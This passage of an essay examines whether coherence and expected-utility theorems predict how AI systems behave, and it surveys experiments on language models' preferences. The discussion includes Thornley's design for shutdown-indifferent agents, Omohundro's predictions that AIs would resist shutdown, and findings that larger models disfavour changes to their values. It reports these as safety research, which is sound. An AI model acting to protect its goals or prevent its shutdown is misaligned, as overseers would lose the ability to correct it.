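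The answer affects Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to build agents that don't resist shutdown, which he published in February 2024 and set out most recently in September 2025. Such an agent would have no preference between futures in which it runs for different lengths of time, so it would have no reason to give up anything to delay its shutdown. The design would fail if capable agents reliably filled the gaps in their preferences.

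### Independence and keeping to a plan

The tutorial's argument for independence uses Allais's puzzle and the switch that costs you two pennies. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond showed that independence follows from two conditions on how an agent makes choices over time. The first, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to carry out its earlier plans. The second, consequentialism as used here, requires each choice to depend only on what can still happen.

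In the switch example, consequentialism requires you to choose between 1A ($1,000,000 for certain) and 1B (a 90% chance of $5,000,000) after the coin lands on tails as if nobody had tossed it. Dynamic consistency requires your plan before the toss to match that choice. So if you prefer 1A to 1B, you must also prefer 2A to 2B, as independence requires.

*On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, accepts this proof and rejects consequentialism. An agent loses both pennies only if it abandons its plan halfway, so dynamic consistency is enough to protect it. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this way of acting resolute choice: the agent picks the best plan for the whole sequence and carries it out without reconsidering. A "sophisticated" agent instead predicts what it will want later and plans around that. If all three agents below have the usual Allais preferences and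 the switch starts at A, they act as follows:

| Agent | Before the toss | After tails | What it has after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides offer by offer | Pays to move to B | Pays to move back | $1,000,000, less two pennies |
| Sophisticated | Leaves the switch at A | Leaves it at A | $1,000,000 |
| Resolute | Pays to move to B | Refuses to pay again | 90% chance of $5,000,000, less one penny |

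The resolute agent pays one penny and gets the gamble it wanted, so it wastes nothing. The sophisticated agent also avoids this pump, but Thornley pointed out in a comment on the post that other pumps work on it. For example, suppose the switch starts at B and someone offers to lock it there for a penny. The sophisticated agent expects to move an unlocked switch to A after tails, so it pays for the lock. It could have had the same gamble for free by leaving the switch alone.

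Thornley also raised Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice. When the coin lands on tails, the resolute agent either still prefers 1A, and so acts against its own preference by refusing to pay, or has come to prefer 1B, and so has given up the preferences it was supposed to defend. The objection is stronger here than it was with the egg, because someone who refuses to move the switch back turns down what they would now rather have, while someone who keeps the album has no preference between it and the egg to go against.

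*On The Independence Axiom* replies that the agent's preferences were always about the whole sequence of events and don't change when the coin lands. This is consistent, but the supporting example is weak. The post describes an investor who maximises the long-run growth rate of their wealth. For bets that multiply wealth, this amounts to maximising the expected value of a utility function, the logarithm of wealth, and so satisfies independence.

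A better reason to expect resolute machines is that keeping to a plan can benefit an agent. In a standard puzzle, you are dying in the desert, and a driver who can predict your behaviour will rescue you only if you will pay $100 once you reach the city. By then you would rather keep the money. An agent that would reconsider at that point never gets the lift, so a capable agent has some reason to become one that doesn't reconsider. Such an agent can violate independence without falling for the two-penny trade.

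Some critics of the post think the Allais choices don't violate independence. Getting nothing after turning down a sure million is more disappointing than getting nothing in a gamble you would probably have lost, so Thornley treats the two as different outcomes. The post's author objects that if we can always redescribe the outcomes, no behaviour could ever violate the axiom. One commenter suggested testing this with a gift to a charity whose result the chooser never learns, which would remove the disappointment. Gustafsson thinks the choices are irrational on other grounds. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) argues from fairly weak assumptions for a restricted version of independence that the Allais choices still violate.

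### Maximisers that are indifferent to waste

The true converse of the page's claim is that an agent with a utility function never picks a dominated option. This seemed to hold except when the options differ only in circumstances with zero probability. In Savage's theory, that exception can cover everything that might happen.

Wakker (1993), in *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance*, gave an example of an agent that satisfies all of Savage's axioms and is willing to exchange an option for one that is certain to turn out worse. *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (2026), a post by Shuo Li about joint work with Jingni Yang, shows that whenever the possible outcomes form a continuous range, such as all amounts between $0 and $2, any agent that satisfies the axioms will be indifferent between some option and another that dominates it.

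The proof relies on Savage's axioms requiring infinitely many possible states of the world, and on his counting every set of states as an event with a probability. The axioms also imply that we can divide any event into two parts with equal probability. A single state can't be divided, so each state must have a probability of zero. If we can number the states 1, 2, 3 and so on, each has a probability of zero even though together they have a probability of 1.

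An option that pays $1 plus 1/n dollars in state n ($2 in state 1, $1.50 in state 2, and so on) pays more in every state than a guaranteed $1. Suppose for simplicity that utility equals dollars. The first thousand states have a total probability of zero, so the extra money in them adds nothing to the expected utility. In every later state the extra is less than a thousandth of a dollar, so the option's advantage in expected utility is also less than a thousandth. If we set aside the first million states instead, the advantage must be less than a millionth. The same argument works for any finite number of states, so the advantage is zero and the agent is indifferent between the two options.

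If there are uncountably many states, the proof needs an extra assumption from set theory, the axiom of constructibility. Wakker concluded that someone could exploit such an agent. *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* leaves open whether this is possible, because the answer depends on further assumptions about how the agent trades. In a separate comment, however, Li wrote that the joint work also yields a simple Dutch book argument against Savage's theory.

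Standard probability theory avoids the result through countable additivity, the rule that the probability of any one of an endless list of separate events happening is the sum of their probabilities. An endless list of zeros sums to zero, so the states in the example could not have a total probability of 1. Mathematicians then have to restrict which sets of states count as events. The problem also does not arise for options with finitely many possible outcomes. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, adds that we can make dominance an axiom. A physical machine can distinguish only finitely many outcomes, so the result gives us no reason to expect a real AI to accept such a trade.

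## Whether a utility function tells us how an AI will behave

Suppose a future AI wastes nothing and has complete preferences, so that its choices fit a utility function. In 2018 Rohin Shah argued that we would still know nothing about what it will do, because every possible behaviour fits some utility function.

### Any behaviour fits some utility function

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) illustrates Shah's objection with a creature that lies on the ground twitching. A utility function can assign 1 to whatever the creature actually does given the whole history of the world up to that moment, and 0 to anything else. The creature maximises this function perfectly, and nobody can show that it is wasting anything it wants.

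The same construction makes the buyer in the pizza example coherent, even though they pay a penny and end up with the slice they started with. The penny is wasted if an outcome consists of a slice and some pennies, but if an outcome is a whole history, the buyer may prefer the history with three swaps. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) makes this point about Yudkowsky's traveller, who spends $150 going in a circle from San Francisco. Grace adds that people often want to make such trips, and that an airline hasn't exploited someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home.

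The words "over outcomes" are therefore very important in the closing claim of Arbital's page. If an outcome can be a whole history, every agent's behaviour fits some utility function, so the claim is true but rules nothing out. Even the behaviour of the agent that can't rank the egg and the album fits some function over histories, although no function over eggs and albums represents its preferences.

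Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, the twitching creature has no use for more matter and energy. Shah claimed that the argument for danger needs a further premise about what AIs will want, which the theorems don't supply, but he wasn't claiming that AIs will be safe.

An obvious repair is to define an outcome as the state of the world at a single moment. The traveller is then back in San Francisco with $150 less, and the route can't make up for the loss. But no theorem requires us to define outcomes this way, and doing so would exclude some ordinary goals. Someone might want at least one person to read their book in each of the next thousand years. The state of the world at the end wouldn't settle whether they had succeeded, since records can disappear or be forged.

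The traveller also never returns to exactly the same state. They are older, and they remember the trip. We can ignore such differences, but then whether we call the traveller inconsistent depends on which differences we think matter. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* concludes that formal coherence is no use for predicting real behaviour. Its author later lost confidence in the post's two definitions of coherence, but stood by the general argument.

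### Replies that assume more about the agent

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but argues that coherence may still help us predict behaviour, because it could make some behaviour much more likely without making the rest impossible. Also, an agent's own preferences may be inconsistent even if an outsider can invent a utility function that fits its behaviour.

Grace imagines an assistant program that agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then takes $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the classes it upgraded for. An observer could say it wanted exactly this series of deals. But if it really wants its user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these differently in each comparison, then it is wasting money by its own standards, and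 both the program and its makers have a reason to change it.

Grace compares this to two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying sitting there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second to drive off eventually.

Grace then argues that such changes usually make an agent more goal-directed, meaning that it more consistently does whatever makes certain outcomes likelier. An agent that sometimes works towards a result and sometimes against it achieves less than one that consistently does either. The agent will also probably end up with a more coherent version of what it already wanted. If it was indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated desire, such as to ride a dolphin.

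The red ball is a doubtful example because this kind of indifference is a preferential gap. An agent that keeps to its plans can have such a gap without wasting anything. Grace also admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become consistent and still make the Allais choices. In a footnote, Grace doubts whether a truly inconsistent agent should, by its own standards, want to reform.

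Wentworth and Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) gets a definite result by specifying that utility depends only on the final state of the world. At each time step, the current state and the agent's action determine the next state. In this setting, some policies are not optimal for any assignment of values to final states, except one that values them all equally, which makes every policy optimal.

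For example, a traveller might be able to move between San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley every day but always stay put. When they start in San Francisco, they could finish in Berkeley but don't, so San Francisco must be at least as good a place to finish. They also stay put when they start in Berkeley, so Berkeley must be at least as good as San Francisco. The two must therefore be equally good. The same reasoning applies to San Jose, so no preference about where to finish can explain why the traveller stays put.

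The general proof works backwards from the final states. A state one step from the end has the value of the best final state reachable from it, and earlier states get their values in the same way. Suppose that at some step the policy goes to A from one state and to B from another, although both were available each time. If the policy is optimal, A and B must have equal value, and so must the final states it reaches from them. If a chain of these equalities connects every final state, the policy is optimal only when all final states have equal value. Otherwise, it is also optimal for some unequal values.

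The theorem doesn't require anyone to offer the agent bad trades, and a version of it holds for agents that are only approximately optimal. But it depends on giving no value to anything before the end. If earlier steps can have value, we can use Shah's construction again and reward each action the agent takes by enough to outweigh everything later, which makes any policy optimal. The theorem is therefore nontrivial only for agents that mainly want to affect a distant result.

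The model also leaves out uncertainty about the current state, and the proof fails if we add that uncertainty. The agent has no memory apart from the state, so the model doesn't cover an agent that follows Thornley's rule, which depends on what the agent has already turned down. The test is also easy to pass, because a policy that reliably avoided one final state and chose haphazardly among the others would still fit some unequal values.

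Both replies therefore need facts about the agent that no theorem provides. Grace's requires the agent to have preferences separate from its behaviour and some way to revise them, while Wentworth and Lorell's requires it to care about a distant result. Training that scores a system on its results gives us some reason to expect the latter, since a system that goes in circles will score badly even if its route maximises some utility function. Researchers have begun to measure how far existing language models fit the description.

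### How consistent language models' choices are

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Each model had to answer A or B. The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, to estimate how often the model preferred each outcome.

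They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the predicted probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If x has an average of 2, y has an average of 1 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

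The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Preference cycles also became rarer with scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a model chose by coin toss. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activations, more accurately in larger models.

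To test expected utility, the researchers added lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and compared each lottery's utility with the average utility of its possible results. The difference shrank as models became more capable, even when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should match the average over the possible candidates. In this second test, the correlation between the difference and a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was about −0.68.

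This is evidence of a trend towards expected utility, but it does not directly test von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Their theorem derives the size of the gaps in utility between outcomes from an agent's preferences between gambles. Mazeika and colleagues estimated those gaps from how reliably a model picks one outcome over another. If the two scales differed, a model could satisfy the axioms and still score badly on this test.

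Their evidence on completeness is weaker. They measured how confidently a model chose and how consistent its choices were when the framing changed, and found that larger models were more decisive. But an agent that is exactly indifferent between two things has complete preferences without being decisive, and a model with a preferential gap must still answer A or B. An even split could therefore mean indifference or a gap, and to tell which, the experimenters would also have to test a slightly improved version of one option.

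Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, also used forced choices, asking twelve models to pick between investments, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. The models' choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive, and the models rejected options that were plainly worse. However, moving an option within the list could change how much a model valued it, and adding a third investment that nobody should choose could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. The order of preference was fairly stable, so these effects changed the choice only when the model was close to indifferent.

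Every model was averse to risk, but to different degrees, and Buchanan and Foster could train an open model to have almost any level of risk aversion they chose. A model's preferences can evidently be consistent and still vary widely depending on its training.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) challenge the idea of a single utility function most directly, in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They had seven open-weight models compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. The models judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life.

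Their test, strong stochastic transitivity, requires more than an absence of cycles. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If it has one ranking and adds the same kind of independent noise to every item, it must pick A over C at least 80% of the time, because A and C are further apart in the ranking than B and C. In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were too large for such noise to explain. They persisted when the researchers held the wording and order of the question fixed.

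One of the models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues think a model may contain several consistent rankings and use one each time it answers. If a third of its answers come from the ranking A, B, C, a third from B, C, A and a third from C, A, B, it will pick A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Voters with consistent preferences can produce a cycle in the same way.

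In most cases, a statistical model with several rankings predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as a model with one. On the runaway-car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, although the method is less reliable when there are as many as five. An extra ranking can reflect confusion about a fact rather than a rival value system. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues also can't rule out a single ranking whose noise is correlated between comparisons.

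These results don't strictly contradict those of Mazeika and colleagues, who allowed some outcomes to have noisier utilities than others. Unequal noise can cause violations of strong stochastic transitivity even with only one ranking, but it can't produce a real cycle like the one with the athlete, because an outcome with a higher average utility should still be chosen more than half the time. The studies also used different models and questions. Cycles should be rarer among 500 very different outcomes than among 50 similar ones, and Chawla and colleagues tested fairly small models. A single utility function may summarize a large model's choices on broad questions well, even if it poorly summarizes a small model's choices on close calls.

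### Whether the preferences affect anything else

A model's consistent answers to "which would you prefer?" matter for safety mainly if it acts on the same preferences elsewhere. Some of those preferences would be alarming if acted on. For example, Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities they fitted for OpenAI's GPT-4o implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

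They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The preferences therefore carry over to another way of asking, but the models are still only stating choices.

Mazeika and colleagues found mixed support for Omohundro's predictions. Larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, as he would have expected of an agent that protects its goals. But larger models were more opposed to gaining power by coercion, and their moderate liking for other kinds of power did not increase with model size. The researchers note that a model's dislike of having its values changed does not show that it actively resists the change.

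Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They first fitted utilities to seven models' choices about policies and about saving the lives of animals and of people from various countries and religions. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting.

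Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese texts. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged 8,400 pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

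An expected utility maximiser that believed the promise would write better for the outcome it preferred. The entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, and no model showed a reliable effect on any task. Other changes to the prompt did affect quality:

| Difference between the two prompts | Entry counted | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred or dispreferred outcome | Preferred | 51.2% |
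| With or without a plea for effort | With | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | Harmful | 40.5% |

The models could therefore write better, and the judges could tell when they did. Larger differences in utility did not change the result, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The models produced no better work for the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than in a competition with nothing at stake.

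A possible explanation is that the models didn't believe in the sponsor. Even a perfect maximiser has no reason to try harder for an outcome it thinks has no chance of happening. Harmful causes made the writing worse, which is some evidence against this explanation, but training to avoid helping with harm could have that effect whether or not the model believed the prompt. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the most capable models, because of the cost. They cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Fitted utilities may predict what a model recommends or refuses better than they predict how hard it tries.

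Models' errors provide a different kind of evidence. An AI that competently pursued the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction each time, while one with no stable goal should go wrong differently on each attempt. Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper, from early 2026, ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and split their errors into bias, the part that stays constant across attempts, and variance, the part that changes. It defined incoherence as the share of the error due to variance. Incoherence rose as models spent longer reasoning and acting. Larger models were more coherent in some settings and less in others.

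A reply on LessWrong in February 2026 argued that the paper overstates its case, and its definition of incoherence does limit what we can infer. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model improves. If bias falls from 8 units to 2 and variance from 2 to 1, incoherence rises from 20% to 33%, although the total error has fallen by 70%. Low incoherence doesn't imply a goal either, because a model that makes the same arithmetical mistake every time is perfectly coherent by this measure. The finding about longer reasoning is still relevant to Omohundro's predictions, since an AI would need to act consistently over long sequences of actions to acquire resources or prevent its own shutdown.
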